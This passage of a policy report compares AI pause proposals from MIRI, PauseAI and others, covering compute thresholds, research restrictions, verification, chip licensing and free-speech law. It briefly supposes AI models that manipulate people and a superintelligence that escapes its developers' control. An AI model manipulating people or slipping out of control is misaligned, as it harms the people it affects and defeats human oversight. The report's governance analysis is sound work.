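1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
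2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems once a year and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct research towards alignment and towards the economic and political problems that superintelligence would cause.
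6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The plan's last stage would lift the restrictions, so the ban is not meant to be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting them, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single project under global monitoring. The draft leaves the final conditions open. Since any amendment needs consensus on the Council, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

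The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. Notice of large training runs would reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's progress for preparation for an attack. But the plan doesn't limit training until its fourth stage, so the early stages wouldn't slow anyone down. If superintelligence is as close as MIRI fears, years of confidence-building might use up the time the agreement is supposed to provide.

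### Political will, state power and secret projects

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments tolerate from nuclear plants. MIRI adds that many policies lack support until they suddenly have it, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public pressure could cause such a shift. This is a fair reason to have a text ready, but it is little evidence about the chances of success. The United States would also have to give up its lead in AI, a drawback that the team acknowledges. A president could accept the 10 per cent figure and still race to develop AI for fear that China was cheating, which is why so much of the draft is about verification.

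The agreement would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres, training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

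The comparison is weaker than it looks because a few people could rule through superintelligence only if they could control it, and MIRI expects that they couldn't. For readers who share MIRI's main fear, the better argument is that surveillance is preferable to extinction. Readers who think that extinction and rule by a few are both unlikely have little reason to accept the surveillance. The proposed control by several countries would also begin with only two, one of which is a one-party state.

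The draft does most to answer the objection that AI projects could be run in secret. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines. Investigators could compare sales records with declared clusters and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum abroad for themselves and their families. Smuggling makes the task harder, and the team thinks that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already reached China illegally. In his talk, Scher acknowledged that the weakest points are finding small data centres and verifying the limits on research.

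A government might also abandon the agreement openly. At the speeds in the draft, 100,000 H100s need less than three hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a country that already had them could complete a much larger training run before others agreed on a response. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give more warning, perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's models. They are optimistic that verification and a readiness to use force would be enough, but say it is hard to predict how well these measures would work.

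## MIRI's proposed limits on AI capabilities research and its publication

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts research into training methods that need less compute, because such methods would weaken the agreement's cap on compute. Article IX sets out how governments would check for such research. PauseAI has a similar proposal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep a halt in place.

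### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII names four kinds of Restricted Research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- ways to train a model across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
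- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip design is on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body would sort Restricted Research into Banned Research, which would have to stop, and Controlled Research, which could continue. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it. The draft has no test for distinguishing the two classes, so the division would largely decide how strict the article is.

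Paragraph 4 forbids member countries from assisting, encouraging or sharing Banned Research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing the work between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each government would have to stop its part of the work.

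Read literally, paragraph 4 binds governments, not individual scientists. A lecturer who taught a banned method would break the law only if their own country had passed a law against it. The notes to the article suggest that countries start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The treaty draft issued with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went further. It restricted any improvement in a frontier model's capabilities or in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the November version allow modest improvements, but ten methods that each cut compute by a fifth would together cut it by almost 90 per cent if their effects combined fully.

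### How governments would check

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them the limits and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in American nuclear secrecy law. In a footnote, they raise the idea of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

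The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If someone reported a much cheaper way to train models, the agency would contain the discovery and inform the Research Controls division. But the United States and China see everything the technical body receives, so a dangerous method discovered in France would go to the two governments best able to use it.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in adjacent areas, and each person's own government could observe the interview. Officials would also monitor these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The employment checks have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. This precedent suggests that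 governments could also pay AI researchers whose jobs the agreement abolished.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Interviewing that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge.

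*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for verifying such limits. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, and automated code review would be best for monitoring known organisations. He also recommends checking every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the new code could reveal what it had done. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

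These plans mostly assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of it by the time an agreement takes effect, and copies of a model are harder to find than human experts. An earlier MIRI list of measures, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), would have developers add a prohibition on accelerating AI research to the rules for their models' behaviour. That might work for closed models, but anyone with an open model's weights could remove the prohibition through further training.

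### Are the limits necessary?

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. The most familiar is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, by an estimated two-thirds a year. At that rate, the sixteen-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to give the same assurance. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a halt of more than a few months would need at least some research limits. It also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a published method, like published weights, would be very hard to take back.

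The past rate might not continue under a halt, because the cap on training would itself slow research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the scale of training. Researchers limited to small runs would have trouble telling which ideas were worth pursuing.

Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is less reassuring. It examined the innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had needed less hardware capacity than eight H100s, or less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. MIRI's draft would let people keep clusters twice that size unmonitored, and would require them to report a run only at ten times that compute. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically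 slow this research, and that governments probably need legal restrictions as well. The case for some limit on the research is therefore strong if a halt is to last for years, even though nobody knows how fast progress would be without large training runs.

The team also worries about sudden jumps in efficiency. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That was about two years of ordinary progress in one step. The Director-General could respond to a similar jump by immediately lowering the compute limits, but this would do little about small clusters that inspectors hadn't found.

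A research ban might not have caught the transformer either. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like a specific application. To ban it, reviewers would have had to foresee what the design could do in much larger models. Sudden jumps in capability are a real danger, but the ban would work best against advances whose importance is obvious beforehand.

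The remaining reason is that approaches other than today's deep learning, such as AI modelled more closely on the brain, might need far less compute, which would make the cap nearly useless. People learn from much less data than current models do, so the team infers that more efficient methods exist. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding them. A ban would also be hardest to enforce on this kind of research, because the team expects that a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. The November draft sensibly restricts other approaches only if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

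### Would publishing a model count?

Article VIII doesn't mention model weights, training code or technical reports, so the answers here are inferences from its wording.

Publishing weights would probably not count as sharing Banned Research, because weights are a product of research and don't reveal the full training method, though the files do show the network's design. Publishing a model that could itself carry out Banned Research might count as assisting that research, or as providing "controlled tools", which paragraph 4 forbids without the draft defining the term. Scher lists limits on the spread of such models as a separate measure, which suggests that a research ban alone would not reliably cover them.

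Training code would be legal if it used only known methods. Publishing code that contained a new method for dramatically cutting the cost of training would presumably be illegal, because the code would reveal at least as much as a scientific paper.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights. Suppose a doctoral student with eight H100s finds one that halves the compute needed to train language models. The book's treaty draft explicitly covers optimisers, so her work would be Restricted Research. Under the November draft, she could argue that halving the compute is not a dramatic reduction, because ordinary progress achieves the same in about eight months. The division might still classify her work as Controlled and review it. If it chose Banned, she could not publish the method, teach it or get a grant to improve it, and developers could not use it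 in any run that needed approval.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. Article VIII encourages this kind of work, so the hospital could publish its results, code and weights. But publishing could be a problem if the engineers sped up the training with a technique that works equally well for language models. They could publish the tumour results without the technique, but other hospitals would find the work harder to reproduce.

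A developer might train an 8-billion-parameter language model with the inspectors' approval, then publish the weights and a technical report. Because approved runs may use only listed methods, the report should contain nothing new about training. The developer could include results from capability and safety tests, since these don't improve a training method. The risk of revealing a new method is greater with models trained below 10²² FLOP, whose methods no inspector has seen. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations submit papers for review before publication, perhaps to automated classifiers. A small developer outside that group would have to decide for itself whether its report could be published.

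### How good are the precedents?

The closest match to Banned Research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" rule, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private researcher working without government help. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that Scher wrote with Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, suggests that this secrecy may have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, and there are no widely publicised reports that anyone else does.

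But a bomb also requires materials that the public can't get, so secrecy was never the only barrier. Someone who learns a better training method needs only chips to use it, and the draft leaves small clusters unmonitored. Congress also relaxed the secrecy rules in 1954 so that scientists could share nuclear research with industry. If a research ban hurt useful AI applications, there would probably be similar pressure to relax it.

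A stronger example of effective secrecy predates the Act. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Nazi Germany. One of these papers contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The secrecy may have changed the course of the German project. But the physicists cooperated voluntarily against a common enemy, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies in countries that distrust each other.

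The Progressive case of 1979 tested the born-secret rule in court. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, and a federal judge blocked it at the government's request. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, which made the order pointless, and the government dropped the case. A new training method would also fit in a letter, so a single publisher could undermine an order against publishing it in the same way.

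MIRI cites cryptography as a precedent for treating software as a weapon. Until 1996, American export rules classed encryption techniques as military goods, which limited their development and use by private companies. Strong encryption is now in ordinary phones and web browsers. The example therefore supports the claim that a government can delay the spread of software methods, but not that it can do so for decades. MIRI's agreement would have the advantage of applying in many countries at once. The team also cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government keep patent applications secret. The act applies only to inventors who apply for a patent, and a researcher can put a training method online without applying.

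In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Asilomar shows that scientists may accept limits if they recognise the danger themselves. But the guidelines restricted certain experiments, not the publication of a whole line of research. AI researchers are also divided about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. That is a large minority, but probably not enough to bring about a voluntary ban.

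### Free speech in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific publication, and a treaty can't override it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret defence study, the test was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

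The student's paper on optimisers would almost certainly not meet that test. It could cause a catastrophe only if somebody used the method to train a dangerous model and that model then did the damage. When the government sued *The Progressive*, it had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. Mark and Scher point out that AI has not yet demonstrated comparable destruction, and may not have done so before a court has to rule.

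Mark and Scher think that training algorithms are probably protected as expression because engineers write and discuss them, but that weights probably are not because they resemble machine instructions. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules that prevented him from publishing an encryption algorithm. The courts that heard his case treated code that programmers read as a form of expression, but not code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

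They are also more hopeful about a licence for releasing models. Courts can accept one if it sets clear criteria, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify a refusal. American law would therefore probably make it easier to restrict open weights than scientific papers, but MIRI's draft restricts papers and has no rule on weights.

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Supporters of a research ban can cite this ruling, but Mark and Scher use it to defend limits on releasing models and still expect a ban on research papers to face the stricter test. They advise Congress to write a law that gives an agency clear authority and includes provisions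 to justify each restraint. Such a law might survive in court if the government used it only with hard evidence, for example after tests showed that a method let people use a few chips to train models capable of designing weapons.

Other parts of paragraph 4 are less open to a free-speech challenge, because ending government grants for banned work or denying it chips doesn't directly stop anyone from speaking. The United States could therefore probably carry out much of Article VIII without a general ban on publication. China has no comparable legal obstacle to such a ban, so the two main members might apply the same article very differently, and each could suspect the other of cheating.

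### Safety research and public judgement

Secrecy could also delay the research that is supposed to end the halt. Methods for making AI systems safer often make them more useful too. For example, training on human ratings was meant to make language models follow people's wishes, and it also made them much better assistants. A similar advance today might count as Restricted Research. MIRI suggests scientific agreement on alignment as a condition for ending the halt, but scientists could hardly reach it if most of them were not allowed to read about the methods.

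The Controlled class is a partial answer, because the division could let some safety research continue under supervision and let the researchers share their results with approved colleagues. But fewer outsiders could check the work for mistakes. The division would also be under pressure to be cautious, since it would be blamed for a dangerous paper and get little credit for a useful one.

The public would also have less information, because people outside the AI companies learn how fast the technology is improving partly from published research. If governments hid new methods, voters and independent experts would find it harder to tell whether the danger justified the ban, and officials could exaggerate the danger. MIRI's best reply is that Article VIII restricts only the publication of methods, so researchers could still publish warnings, including tests of existing models and descriptions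 of accidents, and could argue that the agreement was unnecessary. And if the halt worked, there would be no new frontier models for the public to assess. But reviewers would have to keep to that narrow scope even when a warning was convincing only with technical details.

Scher warns that these checks could lead to political repression and could also harm legitimate research if officials deliberately misuse them or apply them badly. The risk varies with the measure. A whistleblower channel collects little about people who have done nothing wrong, while monitoring software on researchers' computers could record almost everything they do.

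## PauseAI's demands for a global pause

PauseAI also wants to limit the publication of training methods, but only as a long-term measure. It mainly demands an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. A treaty would enforce the pause, and an agency would decide which training runs and products could go ahead. The proposal is only a few pages long, so it leaves open many questions that MIRI's draft agreement addresses.

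### The treaty and the agency

In October 2024, PauseAI asked individual countries to pause immediately, especially the United States, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. It didn't expect any country to maintain a pause for long while its rivals continued, so it also wanted leaders at an AI safety summit to negotiate a treaty for every member of the United Nations to sign.

In a later version dated 4 February 2025, known from a copy on another website, PauseAI complained that the summits had produced nothing legally binding. It called for a faster way of making treaties that would involve both the United States and China and that no single country could veto, but it didn't explain how this would work. A treaty normally binds only the countries that accept it, so a country without a veto could still refuse to join. MIRI's draft, by contrast, gives the United States and China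 a veto each.

The treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would approve model deployments and new training runs above a certain size, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. It would make these approval decisions for every country, unlike the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites but leaves national regulators to decide whether a reactor may operate.

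In extracts from a version that PauseAI published in April 2026, a sufficiently large coalition of countries could also veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, including because they objected to its instructions or values. This veto makes PauseAI's demand for democratic control somewhat more concrete, although many of the governments in such a coalition might not be democratic. PauseAI does not support a single international project like MAGIC because it thinks that would create a single point of failure.

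### More powerful than GPT-4

The treaty would allow some models to be trained only if their safety "can be guaranteed". In the 2024 version these are models more powerful than GPT-4, and a model counts if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It has more than 10¹² parameters.
2. Its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

GPT-4 itself breaks the second condition, since it used about twice that much compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several treaty proposals, in which regulation would begin at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI's figure is the highest of these, and is also the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers, but no ban.

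The parameter limit adds little to the compute limit for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a trillion-parameter model of this kind passes 10²⁵ FLOP after only 1.7 trillion tokens. The parameter limit matters more for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the compute limit, but the model exceeds the parameter limit if inactive parameters count. PauseAI doesn't specify whether they do.

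Developers can also reduce the number of parameters without reducing the computing much. PauseAI cites ALBERT, a 2019 language model, as a more efficient design because it had an eighteenth of the parameters of its predecessor, BERT. But most of that reduction came from reusing the same weights in successive layers, so the computing fell by far less.

The third condition is the strictest, and PauseAI added it to cover small models that might be dangerous. Only this condition covers DeepSeek-V3.2, for example. But applying it requires predicting a model's capabilities before training starts, which PauseAI admits is difficult.

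The February 2025 version is meant to make the prediction more precise. It replaces the comparison with GPT-4 with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That was roughly GPT-4's score. Unlike a fixed amount of compute, a fixed score doesn't become looser as training methods improve. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, whereas PauseAI is most worried about models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code. A developer could also leave exam material out of the training data and produce a strong programming model with a mediocre score.

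PauseAI deliberately leaves "narrow" AI undefined, because companies would have a strong incentive to stretch any definition. It says it does not want to restrict systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI and most future models would remain legal.

### A second limit a thousand times lower

PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example of a suitable limit above which training runs would need the agency's approval. That is a thousandth of the parameter limit in the GPT-4 test. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the compute limit in the GPT-4 test is more than 80,000 times higher. A single H100 can perform that training in less than three days at the chip speed implied by the European Commission's example.

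Today the lower limit would cover nearly every language model used for general work, including many that run on a laptop, and the limit of 10¹² parameters only the very largest. MIRI's draft, which is otherwise stricter, would let anyone train the billion-parameter model without telling an inspector.

A run between the two limits needs the agency's approval, but PauseAI doesn't say on what grounds the agency should refuse, so it could approve almost every application or almost none. PauseAI wants an approval process partly so that researchers can learn from larger systems when they can show that it's safe, which suggests that it expects the agency to approve runs fairly often. The agency would still receive an enormous number of applications from universities, small companies and hobbyists in every country.

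The wording also covers some models that PauseAI says it wants to leave alone. The size limit applies to "AI models" in general, so a hospital would need approval to train a two-billion-parameter model that only finds tumours. A language model with 950 million parameters would need no approval, even if its developer trained it with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount of compute in the Commission's example of a billion-parameter model. A limit on compute, or on both size and compute, would fit PauseAI's purpose better. The billion-parameter limit is only an example, so the treaty's negotiators could make this change without altering the plan.

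### Approval for a release that is final

PauseAI's proposal and FAQ do not mention open weights. The group's clearest statement on them is in its guide *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, which sorts rules by whether they apply to the use of models, deployment, training runs, or hardware and algorithms. One example of a deployment rule is to "disallow deployment and open-sourcing of models with dangerous capabilities". PauseAI therefore opposes publishing dangerous models but has no general objection to open weights.

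PauseAI considers rules at this level too weak on their own because, by the time they apply, a dangerous model already exists and could leak or cause an accident inside the company. It prefers to stop the training run, which also prevents the model from being published.

For models that are trained, the agency would set standards and have independent testers look for dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its model only if the testers found none. The proposal doesn't distinguish between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, so a company might get approval for a chat service and publish the weights a month later. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require a separate decision on publishing the weights.

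That decision would also need a higher standard. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change over time, and the agency could withdraw its approval only from a closed model. Anyone testing a model before publication would therefore have to anticipate both what other people could add to it through post-training and what the agency might later consider dangerous.

No test can currently show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording can change the results considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. AISI has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and PauseAI also warns against relying on evaluations alone. An agency that took these warnings seriously would let developers publish few capable models.

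It would also refuse some harmless ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that a researcher named Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may, for example, answer difficult biology questions but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests tests whose results are easier to interpret, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help. Such trials would be slow and expensive, but a permanent decision like publication may justify them.

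PauseAI has not published a detailed argument about who gains most from open models. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* describes advantages for both defenders and attackers in hacking. Most people who find a vulnerability want to fix it, but an attacker needs to find only one, while a defender needs to find them all.

The rules could also apply to people who download models. PauseAI's guide to the four levels suggests that a ceiling on training might include fine-tuning. If the agency's approval requirement also covered fine-tuning, a student who wanted to adapt an open model with eight billion parameters at home would have to apply to an international agency, and inspectors would have no practical way of knowing if she went ahead without approval.

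### Copyright, liability and long-term limits

PauseAI supports two further measures to slow AI development. The first is a ban on training on copyrighted material. PauseAI expects this to help with copyright disputes and growing inequality, and to slow development by reducing the data available. Most recent writing is automatically copyrighted, so a ban without exceptions would remove most of what language models learn from. If developers could buy permission, the ban would affect small open projects more than the richest companies.

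The second measure would hold developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. A developer that kept its weights private could limit this liability by monitoring its users. One that published them would be liable for crimes by strangers, who might be using altered versions, for as long as copies existed. PauseAI presents liability as an incentive to make models safe, but without an exception or a cap, it might discourage open releases more than the agency's tests would.

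PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. As a long-term measure, it therefore suggests limiting the publication of new training algorithms, including methods for training across scattered machines. It would also limit "runtime improvements", which make an existing model more capable without changing its weights, for example by having it reason step by step or connecting it to tools. MIRI's list of restricted research has no separate category for these. PauseAI's limits on runtime improvements would affect existing open models more than its training rules would, because anyone can apply such improvements to an open model they already have.

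In 2024, PauseAI compared enforcing such limits to enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. By April 2026 it was citing limits on dangerous biological research, which is a closer comparison because both fields involve knowledge with legitimate uses.

Hardware would eventually have to stop improving as well. PauseAI mentions lithography, chip design, photonic chips (which compute with light) and quantum computers. PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally* says that rules must tighten as chips and algorithms get better, and that at some point the risk might be too high to allow better chips. This would affect science, games and ordinary business computing, but PauseAI doesn't try to estimate the harm.

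### A pause button in the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how governments could enforce a limit on training compute. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is one of the eight co-authors, and the work began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. They took most of their mechanisms from an earlier survey by MIRI researchers. Four of these would be built into the chips or data centres:

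| Mechanism | How it works | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | A secure processor sealed in with the chip counts its operations and stops it at the limit | Several years | A developer could split a run into smaller ones |
| Offline licence | The chip stops or slows after a set number of operations unless its owner gets a new licence | Within a year, using firmware | Owners might alter the firmware or forge a licence |
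| Fixed set | Chips can communicate quickly only within a small group | Less than a year | Better methods of distributed training |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights, and an outside body holds the key | 1 to 5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The offline licence comes closest to letting an authority pause training on demand. Suppose ten thousand H100s are training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. At the Commission's speed this takes about 24 days, and each chip performs 10²¹ operations. If each licence covers 10²⁰ operations, a chip needs ten licences, and the authority can stop the run in under two and a half days by refusing the next one. The chips don't have to be online, because the authority can deliver licences on physical media. But unless the firmware can distinguish training from inference, refusing a licence would also shut down services that people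 were using.

Under ControlAI's and MIRI's plans, several developers can train the same open weights in turn and each stay below the limit. FLOP caps could help with this problem. In one design, every secure processor attaches a digital receipt to its results showing how much computing went into them. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers at the start of training and add up all the computing used. Models published before the system existed would have no receipts, so regulators would need a rule for them.

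Fixed sets already look doubtful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training achieved similar results with only about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. This also weakens MIRI's plan to tell training from inference by slowing the links between groups of chips.

Model locking is the mechanism that would affect open weights most directly. A company could train and test a model, but the weights would be encrypted and unusable on other machines until a regulator, or several governments acting together, released the key. Publishing usable weights without permission would be illegal and would also require breaking the encryption.

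Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine these controls with registers of chips and their owners, identity checks for cloud customers, export controls and production quotas. They compare the production quotas to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances. They prefer compute to capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests can only detect known dangers. PauseAI's own proposal differs in that expected capabilities can be enough to trigger a pause.

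PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* asks governments to locate existing AI chips, require suitable firmware and set up a licensing authority to manage the cryptographic keys. Whoever controlled the keys could switch off AI services around the world, which would make the authority a target for hackers and governments. Splitting the keys between several countries would reduce the danger but would also let each of them obstruct the others.

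PauseAI adds that part of the button already exists, because ASML's lithography machines have remote kill switches. Using them would stop production of new chips but leave existing data centres running.

### How a pause might backfire

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* responds to common objections. Several concern defection, such as the risk that if only one country pauses, a less careful one may build superintelligence first. PauseAI proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. The plan relies on the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan to keep chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. PauseAI also argues that secret projects would be less attractive once companies could no longer profit from them.

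This control over chips is already incomplete. PauseAI itself says, in describing the supply chain, that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce AI chips, though with older technology and many defects. PauseAI also thinks that non-state groups would need at least a decade longer than the big companies to train a human-level AI in secret. A group that started from a strong open model would have much less left to do, so the estimate depends partly on which models developers have openly released by then.

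PauseAI argues that China's government is so concerned with control that it has reason to fear uncontrollable AI. It also notes that China was the only country to mention a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. That makes negotiation worth trying, but one remark is weak evidence that China would accept inspections.

Nora Belrose objects that better chips would build up during a pause, creating a hardware overhang. She notes that chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. After ten years at that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing, and after twenty years 256 times as much. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to respond.

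PauseAI replies that it would also pause the relevant hardware improvements, and would not allow training to resume until developers knew how to make it safe. The reply works if both conditions hold. But algorithmic improvements could also build up during a pause, and they are harder to stop. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI estimates, it would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. A pause would probably slow this decline a great deal, but raising the limit in small steps would still be safer than removing it at once, and PauseAI has no schedule for raising it gradually.

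PauseAI is inconsistent about when the pause should end. One reply says it should end when there is "a good enough consensus" that people know how to build aligned AI, and another says it should end when provably safe AI is possible. Experts might reach a consensus without a proof, and a proof for a large neural network may never be possible. The inconsistency matters because PauseAI relies on clear conditions for restarting to answer the objection, which it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a pause could last too long and deprive people of AI's benefits.

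Others think pausing now is too early. PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline will be the earliest one possible. Taken as a general rule, this advice doesn't account for how unlikely the earliest deadline is or for the downsides of acting. PauseAI argues more convincingly that an early pause leaves room for mistakes, because a few violations or an unexpected discovery would be less likely to lead straight to superintelligence.

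Another objection is that a pause on training may no longer stop progress. Tan, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that PauseAI designed its plan when most gains came from larger training runs, whereas they now come increasingly from using more compute to answer each question. He also suggested that training had already slowed by itself, which now looks wrong because the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. His point about inference still holds. PauseAI wants to restrict runtime improvements, but it proposes no limit on how much compute people may use to run a model that is already legal.

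PauseAI's hardest problem may be political compromise. It expects governments to adopt something different from its proposal, and admits that a pause in one country, or an international one without proper enforcement, might be worse than none. Its remedy is to state clearly and consistently what it wants. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post from the group, calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and argues that a movement needs one clear demand. A simple demand is easier to campaign for, but it does little to help legislators tell a useful partial measure from a harmful one.

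## Compute caps and conditional pauses from other advocates

PauseAI would stop training at about the level of GPT-4. Other advocates would let developers train models far beyond that level, until they reach a fixed compute limit or official testers find a model too dangerous. One of these plans would ban new open-weight models but require companies to publish their research, which is almost the reverse of MIRI's proposal.

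### Two caps in *Keep the Future Human*

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out his plan in a 2025 essay. Its policy chapter, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes one cap on the total computing behind anything a model produces and another on how fast the model may run. Governments would start with these figures and adjust them:

| | Developers must report | Hard cap |
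|---|---|---|
| Total compute for training and running the model | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Speed at which the model runs | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

The cap on total compute is a thousand times MIRI's limit and nearly 50 times the training compute of GPT-4. No developer had used that much when Aguirre wrote. He expects the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but not AGI. The cap on speed applies to a whole system of connected models, so a developer couldn't get around the first cap by linking a huge number of copies of a smaller model.

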